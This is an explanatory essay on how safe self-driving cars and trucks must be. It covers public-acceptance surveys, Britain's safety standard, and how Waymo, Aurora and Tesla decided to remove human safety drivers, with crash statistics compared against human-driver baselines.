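The best-known figure comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), which reports a survey of 499 people in China. About half of them considered human-driven cars and the rest self-driving ones. They rated death rates from 1 in 1,000 people a year to 1 in 10 million on a four-step scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers estimated what rate a given share of the participants would accept. Liu, Wang and Vincent later ran the survey with 549 people in South Korea for *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. In both countries, interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls.

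| Chance of dying in a year | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Actual risk on the roads | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 11,800 |
| Risk that half would accept from human-driven cars | 1 in 480,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Risk that half would accept from self-driving cars | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 450,000 |

Averaged across different levels of acceptance, people in China would accept 4.7 times less fatal risk from self-driving cars than from human-driven ones, and people in South Korea would accept 5.5 times less. The researchers summarize this as "four to five times as safe" and call it the tolerable level. The figure compares the risks people said they would accept from each kind of car. Compared with the actual death rate, half the Chinese participants wanted self-driving cars to be about 376 times safer, and half the Koreans wanted them to be about 38 times safer. The 2019 paper puts its stricter level,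 "broadly acceptable," at roughly a hundredth of the current risk.

By the same measure, half the Chinese participants wanted human drivers to be about 90 times safer than they are, yet people in China use the roads every day. Stated limits are evidence of what people would like, and perhaps of how far they trust a technology, but they poorly predict what people will tolerate. In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the Chinese survey team called its result a single survey and "not conclusive". The Korean results make the gap between the two kinds of car more believable, but the two countries' absolute limits differ by a factor of more than four.

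The team also asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, each as safe as the average driver. The students found the self-driving car's risk less acceptable, and their lower trust in it accounted for this better than fear did. Since trust differed even at equal safety, a better safety record alone may not make people accept self-driving cars as readily as human drivers.

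Shariff and colleagues tested another explanation, that people compare the car with themselves. Among 1,745 Americans in a nationally representative YouGov survey, the median respondent thought that 66 percent of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Those who rated their own driving highly also wanted the car to be safer. Only 11 percent of those asked would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver.

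That self-rating is more plausible than it looks. If a tenth of driving is ten times as dangerous as the rest, as in the earlier example of drunk, tired and distracted drivers, 47 percent of crashes would disappear if everyone drove like the careful majority. The researchers therefore asked for a rank in a second survey of 896 people. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of American drivers. Most people were clearly overconfident in this survey, since only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver.

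In a third study, the researchers told about half of 1,925 online participants that people tend to overrate themselves. Those participants lowered their ranking of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also became less demanding of human taxi drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not detectably change. Overconfidence is therefore associated with high demands but does not clearly cause them, and telling people they drive worse than they think probably won't make them accept robotaxis.

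Recent British research has focused more on attitudes than on numbers. A survey by DG Cities, a London innovation company, found that many people did not treat safety as a priority, but that making self-driving cars safer than careful human drivers could greatly increase support. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reported in November that British people were the least comfortable with riding in a driverless car, and that job losses worried them most. A lower crash rate would not address that worry.

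### Launching early or waiting

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used a model published by RAND to argue for launching self-driving cars when they are only 10 percent safer than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. According to Shariff and colleagues, the model showed that the early launch would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting for near-perfect cars. The early cars start saving lives sooner, and developers improve the software faster by learning from a large fleet.

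A simplified example shows how much depends on that second effect. Suppose driverless cars could take over a fifth of American driving, and that human drivers now cause about 8,000 of the country's 40,000 annual road deaths in that fifth. Cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers would save 800 lives a year, and cars that are 90 percent safer would save 7,200.

- If the early fleet takes ten years to become 90 percent safer, and developers without a large fleet would take 15, launching early saves 44,000 lives over the 15 years. Of these, 36,000 come from the faster improvement.
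- If developers could reach 90 percent in ten years either way, through simulation and small test fleets, launching early saves only 8,000 lives.
- If early crashes also cause a public backlash that delays the better cars by two years, 14,400 lives are lost to the delay, and launching early does more harm than good.

Liu and colleagues raise a possible backlash as an objection to early launches. Public willingness to ride also matters, because self-driving cars can't save lives if people refuse to use them. But Shariff and colleagues point out that passengers often become comfortable soon after getting in, so surveys of people who have never been in a robotaxi may overstate the resistance.

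More basically, no company can know at launch that its cars are 10 percent safer, because measuring a death rate that precisely would take billions of miles of driving. A rule to launch at 10 percent safer therefore has to mean launching when the evidence suggests the cars have reached that level, and the evidence may be wrong.

If the estimate is right, today's road users benefit on average as well as future ones, so the objection that they bear a risk for other people's sake is much weaker. If the cars are actually 10 percent more dangerous than human drivers, the example fleet causes 800 extra deaths a year until someone discovers the error, and later road users benefit from what developers learn from those deaths. Waiting also harms people, as supporters of an early launch can point out, but a company that launches on a mistaken estimate exposes particular people to a risk they would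 not otherwise have faced.

### Drug trials and road tests

Medicine, like robotics, sometimes has to expose people to a danger to learn about it. A new drug typically goes first to a few dozen people, then to a few hundred patients, and then to several hundred or a few thousand. Researchers decide in advance what conditions must be met before the next stage, and can stop the trial if the drug does unexpected harm. Staged testing of robots also increases exposure as confidence grows.

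Robotaxi tests and drug trials have similar statistical limits. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the trial can rule out only a rate above about 1 in 1,000. Rarer effects may appear after approval, so drug regulators keep collecting reports. They don't expect a trial to prove that a drug is harmless, and it would be unreasonable to expect a test to prove that a robotaxi is.

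Drug trials have a better comparison group, however, because researchers assign patients at random to the new drug or an alternative. A robotaxi developer usually chooses its own streets and hours, then looks for records of human drivers in similar conditions. A company like Uber, with robotaxis and human drivers on one app, could randomly assign suitable trips to one or the other. Comparing serious injuries would still take an enormous number of trips, but the company could compare hard braking or minor crashes much sooner.

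The comparison with clinical trials fails most clearly on consent. A patient hears about the known risks, agrees to take part and may leave at any time. A robotaxi passenger can do roughly the same, and a safety driver accepts the risk as part of the job. But a pedestrian usually doesn't know a road test is happening and can avoid it only by staying off the street. It would be impossible to get consent from everyone who might cross a test car's path.

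Emergency medical research is a closer parallel, because unconscious patients can't consent to a trial. American rules allow some of these trials without individual consent, but researchers must consult the community beforehand, tell the public about the trial and have an independent committee monitor the results. The treatment must also offer the patients themselves a prospect of benefit. A robotaxi trip could meet that last condition by replacing a more dangerous human-driven trip, but an empty test car could not, because it only adds traffic.

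This parallel suggests that officials could consent on the public's behalf, but they don't always have the power. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that the national government permits testing on London's roads and that Transport for London, the city's transport authority, has no say. A company needs the authority's consent only when it wants a permit for a passenger service. By then the riskiest part of the testing may be over. The committee wants the government to give London the power to issue these permits.

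Independent review is also weaker for cars than for drugs. An ethics committee can refuse a drug trial, and the American drug regulator examines detailed results for individual patients, even though the company usually pays for the study. California asks a robotaxi company to describe its safety case but doesn't require all the evidence. When the British government asked for views in 2025, some respondents said its reliance on manufacturers' safety cases compared poorly with how medicines are regulated.

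### Britain's search for a standard

Britain has tried longer than most countries to agree on a safety standard for self-driving cars. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, asked people to consider three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how to define this. In 2022 the commissions recommended that ministers publish a standard. The government of the time proposed "competent and careful", which 56 percent of respondents supported and 39 percent opposed.

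The 2024 Act requires safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers. Ministers still had to choose between equivalent and higher, and officials sought evidence on this from June to September 2025. The government received 80 responses, 65 of them from organizations, according to its summary, *Automated vehicles*. The organizations included 11 safety and road-user groups, ten research and professional bodies, nine insurers, seven trade bodies and seven developers or manufacturers. No disability group responded, although several answers questioned whether the cars would recognize wheelchair users.

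| Proposal in the 2025 call for evidence | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| How to use the safety principles before cars go into service | 45 percent | 23 percent |
| How the principles should shape requirements before service | 41 percent | 26 percent |
| How to use them once cars are in service | 57 percent | 13 percent |
| Include a principle on equality and fairness | 85 percent | 10 percent |
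| Leave out separate principles on cybersecurity, explainability and driving without human monitoring | 61 percent | 26 percent |

The remaining respondents were neutral or unsure. Officials asked about the level of safety in open questions, so there is no similar count for the main dispute. Some respondents thought "careful and competent" was too low because it seemed to accept the current number of deaths, and they expected more of machines that never get tired. One suggestion was to make the cars ten times safer than human drivers. Others thought the standard was realistic and warned that a higher one would raise costs, delay launches and drive investment elsewhere. Industry respondents added that nobody had defined "higher" in measurable terms, which is also true of "careful and competent".

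In June 2026 the government proposed the lower option, equivalence, and set no number. Its consultation paper, also called *Automated vehicles*, points out that early fleets are small, crash rates vary between types of road, police records miss some collisions, and casualty figures arrive too late to help decide whether to launch.

British drivers cover roughly 210 million miles for each road death, so a company would need about 630 million miles without a death to show that its cars do no worse. A fleet of a hundred cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 126 years to cover that distance. This is a good argument against making a death rate the condition for launch, but a weaker one against publishing a target for the annual reviews. Those reviews could begin with more common events, such as injuries, and make the estimate more precise each year.

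The government also held six public workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported the proposed standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. But they often found its wording ambiguous. They described good driving in terms of behavior, such as anticipating hazards, rather than crash rates, and the draft does the same.

The draft principles still depend on numbers indirectly, however. The tenth requires any comparison with human drivers to use British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Police records show how often people crash, but not how many miles careful people drive without crashing, so somebody will have to estimate that baseline. The draft also leaves room for dispute about fairness. The consultation paper states that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group of road users, but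 the draft wording rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in a group's risk.

The consultation closed on September 9, 2026. ITS UK, a trade association for transport technology, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The final version needs Parliament's approval, and the government expects the wider rules to be in place in the second half of 2027. The London Assembly Transport Committee reports that companies hope to start passenger services in London before the end of 2026, so the first passengers may ride before the standard applies.

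Different groups also want different kinds of proof. In summer 2019, a little over a year after the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving division asked RAND which ways of judging safety appealed to developers, the public and others. RAND's *Safe Enough* distinguishes between measurements (such as crash rates), processes (such as following an engineering standard) and thresholds (such as outperforming a human driver). In the British responses, several industry respondents wanted to rely on the safety case that the UN rules require, which is mostly evidence of a sound process. Many others wanted figures for crashes and near misses, separated by type of road user, so a developer could satisfy the first group without convincing the second.

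### The numbers that companies keep to themselves

Most of the data that could narrow these disagreements belongs to companies with an interest in the answer. The British consultation paper cites Waymo's research and an insurance study that used Waymo data to support its expectation of safer roads. Waymo's research found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles. The government acknowledges that this is one operator's record and that others may do worse. The London committee remains unconvinced that American results will carry over to London's more complex streets. It also heard a former San Francisco transport director question the companies' safety claims. Both positions are reasonable, because the record is good evidence that driverless cars can be safer than people in some cities but can't show how a different company's car will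 behave in London.

Companies also set their own targets and seldom publish them. Zoox has numerical goals for crashes, injuries and deaths, and Waymo describes its launch criteria without the numbers. They have reason not to publish targets, because lawyers for victims' families could quote them in court. Human drivers cause about ten deaths in a billion miles, so a company that covered a billion miles a year and aimed to halve that rate would be announcing that it expected to kill about five people a year. Officials have a similar reason to avoid numbers, because a minister who approves a limit shares the blame for the deaths it allows.

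Keeping the target secret can also hurt the companies. After a death, the public can't tell whether it fits a generally safe record or shows that the company misjudged its cars, and may assume the worst. A regulator could see the target in confidence before launch and later publish whether the fleet had met it. That would protect the company from some bad publicity, though the public would still have to trust the regulator to choose a sensible number.

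The British respondents were similarly divided over the data collected after launch. Several wanted mandatory reports of all incidents, including near misses, and independent checks on the companies' figures. Some industry respondents called measures such as near misses neither useful nor practical, and a couple wanted companies' data combined and anonymized. They had a fair point that raw figures can mislead without information about where and when the cars were driving.

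Combining companies' data can also mislead. Suppose one company has three injury crashes in 9 million miles and another has seven in 1 million. Together they have one injury crash per million miles, which might look acceptable, but the second company's rate is 21 times the first's. The second company would gain most from the combined figure, while the first would have good reason to publish its own rate.

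## Deciding to remove the last human

Without an agreed threshold, American developers mostly decide for themselves when a vehicle no longer needs its safety driver. California makes them apply for a permit, but Texas had no such permit when Aurora and Tesla began their services there in spring and summer 2025. Waymo, Aurora and Tesla have all run vehicles in which nobody in the front seats was expected to take over, but some have published much more of their reasoning for that step than others.

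### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo makes this decision repeatedly. It repeats the analysis behind its first driverless service before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria it uses.

| What it tests | Criterion | What Waymo looks for |
|---|---|---|
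| Crashes and injuries | Collision avoidance testing | Good enough results against a model of an attentive driver |
| | Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| | High-severity assessment | Performance in situations likely to injure someone badly, and how often engineers still discover new ones |
| | Vulnerable road users | The overall pattern of encounters with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
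| Conduct in traffic | Rules of the road | Obedience to traffic law in test scenarios and in real driving |
| | Impeded progress | How often a car stops wrongly, crawls or needs staff to fetch it |
| Engineering | System safety | A finished analysis of breakdowns, design weaknesses and misuse, with the larger risks reduced |
| | Verification and validation | A passed test for each written requirement, and an estimate of the risk where a test failed |
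| | Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates | A decision on every bug, based on the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| | Risk management | Approval and timely resolution of each risk above "very low" |
| | Field safety | Staff who watch the fleet for new dangers and can suspend the service |

System safety, verification, risk management and field safety mainly test the company's own work. This is useful because a fleet could drive a million miles without incident even if nobody had worked out what the car would do if its backup brakes failed. Impeded progress covers a problem that crash counts miss. A car that stops in a traffic lane may never hit anything, but it can hold up an ambulance, and Waymo's cars did block streets during San Francisco's power cut.

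The high-severity assessment also has to allow for dangers nobody has thought of, which is why Waymo tracks how often engineers find a new one. Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If 20 of 2,000 dangerous events were the only ones of their kind, that chance is about 1 percent. The paper doesn't give Waymo's rate or explain how low it would have to be.

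Waymo's reviewers first use a new measure as background information and may add it to the formal criteria once they trust it. Waymo separately reviews whether the operations staff are ready and can handle an incident. It may add further reviews when it changes the sensors or the vehicle itself.

### How Waymo approves a release

Every criterion has an owner, a specialist who runs the method, recommends a target and reports how the new release performed. A steering committee of senior engineers and managers reviews these targets and reports, then drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets and, later, the release.

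Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each round of evaluation. Suppose the target is at most one stranded car in 10,000 trips, and the new software strands one in 8,000. Managers who had not committed to a number could persuade themselves that one in 8,000 was acceptable all along. With a target on record, they have to admit the release missed it and explain why they want to go ahead.

Setting a target in advance prevents the board from lowering it after seeing the results, but the board can still choose an easy target at the start. Waymo tries to limit bias by having a separate team write the safety case and another internal reviewer check it, but all of these people work for Waymo.

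No criterion formally takes priority over the others, and missing one target seldom decides the outcome. The board has to weigh all twelve together because nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number, as Favarò and colleagues explain. A single event can still block a release or restrict one already in service, and both have happened at Waymo.

A good argument for using judgment here is that rejecting new software that hits fewer pedestrians but stops in the road slightly too often would keep more dangerous software in service. But judgment also lets a board under pressure excuse a failure that should have stopped the release. An outsider can't tell which has happened, because the paper includes neither targets nor results. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks, after a more precise discussion of what to measure. That order is reasonable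 for a common standard, but Waymo could publish its own targets without waiting for one.

The board also decides how the release happens, and can limit it in four ways:

- It can narrow the operating domain, for example by leaving out dense fog.
- It can install the software on a few cars first and on the rest of the fleet later.
- It can cap the total miles the fleet may drive.
- It can divide those miles among cities according to how well it understands each one. Two cities may both be within the software's limit for rain, but one may get far more downpours close to that limit.

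Suppose the review predicts one serious injury per 5 million miles, but the evidence can't rule out one per million miles. A cap of 500,000 miles would keep the expected number of serious injuries to 0.1 at the predicted rate and 0.5 at the worse rate. The cap mainly limits harm, because even 500,000 miles without a serious injury would rule out only rates above about one per 167,000 miles. The board therefore has to rely largely on other evidence when deciding whether to raise the cap.

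### Aurora's safety case

Aurora based its decision on a completed safety case for one route, the highway between Dallas and Houston. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) organizes the case around five principles. The truck must drive proficiently and fail safely, and the company must keep improving, withstand attacks and incidents, and be trustworthy.

Aurora had already finished several safety cases for trucks with safety drivers. Those cases relied partly on claims about how the drivers were hired and trained and whether they could control the truck. Without a driver, those claims no longer applied, so Aurora needed others to replace them. If a tire blows out, for example, the truck has to detect the damage, check its remaining systems and pull over. It has backup steering, braking, power and computing for such failures. Remote staff can suggest what to do, but they can't drive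 the truck.

As part of its evidence, Aurora reconstructed fatal crashes that involved heavy trucks on the route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of them, its software could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and in simulation the software prevented all 29. This is good evidence that the software would avoid many human mistakes, but little evidence about crashes its own mistakes might cause, because records of human drivers can't include such crashes.

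Aurora also used test tracks to cover situations its trucks had not encountered on public roads. The trucks had never come across a person lying in their lane, so staff recorded people lying in different positions in a lane on a closed track.

At Aurora, a Safety Review Board of senior leaders decides whether to launch, and the chief executive, Chris Urmson, is ultimately accountable for safety. Axios' *How safe is safe enough? That's the question for autonomous vehicles* (2025) reports that Aurora promised not to begin until it had closed its safety case, which it described as 99 percent complete at the end of January 2025. A closed case can still include failed tests, because when a requirement fails, the board can accept the risk as it stands instead of having engineers fix the problem or reduce the risk. The 99 percent figure is therefore not very informative, since the last 1 percent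 might have been paperwork or a problem with the brakes.

Aurora also considers business and legal risks in its release process. Any employee can report a danger that might justify grounding the fleet, which gives people outside the board some influence, though mostly after a decision has been made.

### The observer returns to the front seat

On May 1, 2025, Aurora announced regular driverless freight service between Dallas and Houston. An observer rode in the back seat but did not operate the truck, according to Trucking Dive. Just over two weeks later, the company moved the observer to the driver's seat.

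Paccar, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, had asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because of "certain prototype parts" in the truck. In *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, Urmson (2025) wrote that Aurora was confident it didn't need anyone there, citing nearly 10,000 requirements, 2.7 million tests and more than 6,000 driverless miles. The tests may be strong evidence, but driving 6,000 miles without a crash adds little, because it can rule out only crash rates above one per 2,000 miles.

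Neither company identified the parts, and Paccar declined to comment, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025). Paccar may have known of a weakness that Aurora had missed in its safety case, or it may have seen the same evidence and been less willing to accept the risk, since its name was on the truck. The public had no way to tell which explanation was right, even though Aurora had published a long safety report a few months earlier.

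Urmson insisted that the observer would not drive, but Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reported that this person could intervene if needed. Aurora still counted its miles as driverless. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the company passed 100,000 of them with five trucks and what Aurora called a perfect safety record. By July 2026 it had nearly 440,000, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*. These miles are as informative as truly driverless ones only if the observers never took over.

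On July 22, 2026, Aurora introduced trucks from another manufacturer, International, that don't require anyone in the cab. On longer routes, a roadside specialist may ride in the back to help with problems like a blown tire, but does not monitor the driving. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) calls the launch a "reboot" of Aurora's driverless operations. The new trucks began on the familiar route between Dallas and Houston (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). Starting there was sensible because Aurora was changing the vehicle and removing the observer at the same time.

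Paccar did not change its position. On July 28, its chief executive, Preston Feight, emphasized that it would not take drivers out of its autonomous trucks yet, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora then had 25 trucks, only a handful of them from International, and planned to have a couple of hundred by the end of the year. Paccar and Aurora are still working together on a later generation.

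*California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed. California requires companies to start testing with a safety driver, so Aurora must use one there while its trucks in Texas run with empty cabs.

### Tesla's service in Austin

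Tesla opened its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars and a human monitor in the front passenger seat of each. Within days, federal regulators asked about apparent traffic violations, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Tesla does not appear to have published a safety case for this launch or any later step.

In December, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company was testing cars with nobody aboard. On January 22, 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers without a monitor. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that "a few" cars in the fleet were operating this way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). InsideEVs reported that a rider's video appeared to show a chase car following one of them. Starting with a few cars, and perhaps a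 chase car, was cautious, but people outside the company had to learn about these precautions from social media posts and a passenger's video.

The best evidence that the whole Austin fleet had lost its monitors came from a crowdsourced tracker, which recorded 170 rides in 54 cars over two weeks in August, none with a monitor (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised*). If one ride in 50 still had a monitor, the chance of seeing none in 170 rides would be only about 3 percent. Volunteers don't choose rides at random, though, so Tesla could have provided much stronger evidence by publishing its own figures.

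An empty front seat also doesn't show how much remote staff help. Tesla doesn't disclose how often they intervene or how many cars each person covers, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. In a video from that month, a car hesitates in front of a row of plastic posts, backs up and eventually drives through them. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether remote staff were involved.

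Tesla went further on September 3, when it began carrying the public in parts of Austin in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Federal standards generally require all three. Tesla had not announced an exemption and appeared to be relying on its own certification that the car complies, according to *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026). NHTSA said the next day that it was evaluating the situation. Zoox, by contrast, had obtained federal clearance before charging for rides in its own car without a steering wheel.

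American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks afterward. In Europe, a vehicle needs official approval before it can carry passengers. The American system lets a company launch sooner, but the public bears the risk while the regulator works out whether the company was right.

### What Tesla's crash reports show

Tesla's driverless cars had 24 reported crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September, or about one every 83,000 miles, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). The newsletter is critical of Tesla and uses federal data. The service had another 19 crashes with monitors aboard, and two of those crashes injured someone.

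This rate can't be compared directly with the human average, because companies have to report some minor crashes that ordinary drivers would not. These totals don't establish the claim in the newsletter's title that the robotaxis have become less safe than humans.

Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, and one of them put someone in the hospital. If the underlying average had stayed at three a month, the chance of nine or more in August would have been less than half a percent. The increase is therefore unlikely to be chance, but it may reflect more driving, because more cars seem to have been running without monitors by then. Tesla could resolve this by publishing its driverless miles for each month.

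A remote operator was driving the car in five crashes, which may overlap with the cases above, depending on whether a monitor was aboard. Three of the five happened after January 22. In four, the car had stopped or could not continue on its own before the operator took over. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, had described one such report in July, which Tesla classified as a remote operator collision. But according to Motorhead, two of the five reports left the remote operator out of the relevant field and mentioned them only in the written description.

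Tesla moved some of the human's job from the car to remote drivers, and remote driving led to some crashes. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 include no crash with a remote operator driving. These counts don't show whether remote driving is more dangerous than leaving a stuck car in the road, because Tesla doesn't publish how often remote driving works without trouble.

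### Who could have stopped them

| | Waymo | Aurora | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Safety Board, after reports from each criterion's owner and a steering committee | Safety Review Board, with the chief executive accountable | No published process |
| What outsiders can check | The criteria, the approval process and crash data, but not the targets | The outline of the safety case and crash data, but not most of the evidence | Crash data, riders' videos and volunteers' tracking |
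| What could stop the step | Poor results overall or one serious event | An open safety case or an objection from the truck maker | No published condition, but regulators can intervene |

Tesla may have tested its cars thoroughly in private, and a company with a well-documented process can still make a bad decision. Publishing the process helps mainly because it lets outsiders hold the company to it. If Waymo launched without setting targets, or Aurora launched before completing its safety case, employees and regulators could point to a broken promise, but Tesla made no comparable promise.

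State law also affected what each company could do. Tesla still had safety drivers in its Bay Area service when it removed its first monitors in Austin, and it had not applied for California's driverless permit by the spring. A Texas law passed later in 2025 requires state authorization for commercial driverless vehicles, but companies obtain it largely by certifying that they meet the requirements.

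Paccar is the only outsider known to have got a person put back in the front seat at any of the three companies' launches. It had no legal power over road safety, but Aurora needed its trucks and its future cooperation. This check was useful but not dependable, because Paccar answered to its shareholders and didn't have to explain itself, and Aurora eventually resumed with another manufacturer's trucks.

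### The case for independent review

The people who approve a launch usually work for a company that loses money until it launches. Aurora, for example, lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2 million. An independent reviewer has less reason to overlook a weak argument. The reviewer can also examine confidential evidence, which would answer the objection that openness gives away trade secrets.

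Axios noted that voluntary reports vary in depth and rigor, and that some read like marketing brochures. Gatik has hired an outside auditor to validate parts of its safety case, and Waymo and Aurora have also paid for reviews.

TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, audited how Waymo creates and manages its safety case. Waymo (2025) reports that the auditors read its policies, interviewed staff and found that the program met an international standard and an industry consortium's guidance. The auditors also spent several days observing Waymo's remote assistance. In 2024, TÜV SÜD had audited Aurora's safety management and interviewed employees, some of them chosen at random. These audits can show that a company follows its own procedures, but not whether its targets are strict enough or its vehicles meet them.

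A 2026 review of Aurora examined the evidence more closely. Edge Case, a safety consultancy, spent three months examining the structure of the whole safety case and chose a sample of the claims to check. It concluded that hard facts supported the sampled claims. Sampling is good at finding widespread problems but can easily miss rare ones. If 10 of 1,000 claims were unsound, a reviewer who checked 50 at random would have only about a 40 percent chance of finding any of them. If 100 were unsound, the chance would be more than 99 percent.

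Aurora hired Edge Case, and Urmson sits on Edge Case's board of directors. Edge Case disclosed this and says he has no part in choosing projects or influencing reports. The review may well be sound, but a skeptic has good reason to want a reviewer with no such connection. Aurora also has an outside advisory board that meets monthly and includes a former head of NHTSA, but its published role is to advise, not to approve launches.

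Opponents of mandatory review can point out that company engineers understand the system far better than an outside reviewer does. A weak reviewer might demand tests that are easy to inspect instead of those that matter, and a favorable report could make the public trust a car too much. A deeper problem is that there is no agreed threshold for how safe a car must be. A reviewer can check whether a car meets its target, but asking the reviewer to choose the target only moves the moral judgment to someone who may have no more right to make it.

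Review also takes time. If a company released new software every month and each audit took three months, the audits would always lag behind the software, and useful fixes would have to wait. That delay is a strong argument against reviewing every update, but a much weaker one against reviewing the first driverless launch, which a company knows about long in advance.

A review at that point would be most useful if the regulator chose the reviewer and the company paid. The reviewer could see the targets before the results, examine failed tests as well as passed ones, and report any risks the company had decided to accept. The regulator would also need the power to delay the launch, because otherwise a company could receive a critical report and remove the safety driver anyway.

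## Checking the decision afterwards and restoring safeguards

A company removes the last human because it predicts that its vehicles will cause acceptably little harm without one, and it can check that prediction once they are on the road. Waymo doesn't publish the collision estimates it makes before each release, so outsiders compare the results with a baseline for human drivers instead.

### Building the human baseline

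The human baseline has to come from similar roads. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on highways outside the Interstate system, the most dangerous type of road, is about five times the rate on the Pennsylvania Turnpike, the safest. If the state average were three times the turnpike's rate, a robotaxi that drove only on the turnpike and killed twice as many people per mile as human drivers there would still look a third safer than the average Pennsylvania driver.

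Waymo takes its baseline from police records in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown, for an average of 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70 percent of its driving downtown should be compared with a baseline of 4.8. If the fleet has 3.5 crashes per million miles, its rate is 25 percent above the city average but 27 percent below the rate for human drivers on the same streets.

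Both sides of the comparison also have to count the same kinds of events, and many crashes that robotaxi companies report are very minor. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41 percent of those Waymo reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Waymo therefore bases its main comparisons on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

Another mistake is to compare a rate of crashes with a rate of crashed vehicles. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Per million miles driven, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so 3.3 is the fair comparison. Using 1.9 would make the robotaxis look about 70 percent worse than they are.

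Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, including an estimated 32 percent of those with injuries. Correcting for this means dividing the recorded injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. Waymo makes this correction for injury crashes in general, but not for airbag crashes or serious injuries. This probably makes Waymo look worse in comparison with human drivers, since people must leave a few of those crashes unreported too.

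The vehicles are harder to match, so the comparison can be skewed by what Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy, where better brakes make up for worse driving. They cite an analysis of a driver-assistance feature that found a similar effect. The estimated crash rate was 11 percent higher with the feature on than with it off, yet the cars that had it were still much safer than the American average.

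Better vehicle equipment doesn't seem to explain much of Waymo's safety record. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models with modern driver assistance. It had 88 and 86 percent fewer property damage claims than those same groups.

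### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes on surface streets with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the crash reductions Waymo publishes. Waymo shows its confidence intervals as bars on a graph, so the intervals in the table are approximations calculated from the counts by a standard method. They ignore any error in the expected number for human drivers.

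| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95 percent | 85 to 99 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82 percent | 79 to 85 |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 percent | 77 to 85 |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93 percent | 85 to 97 |
| Injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86 percent | 74 to 94 |
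| Injury, with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82 percent | 63 to 92 |

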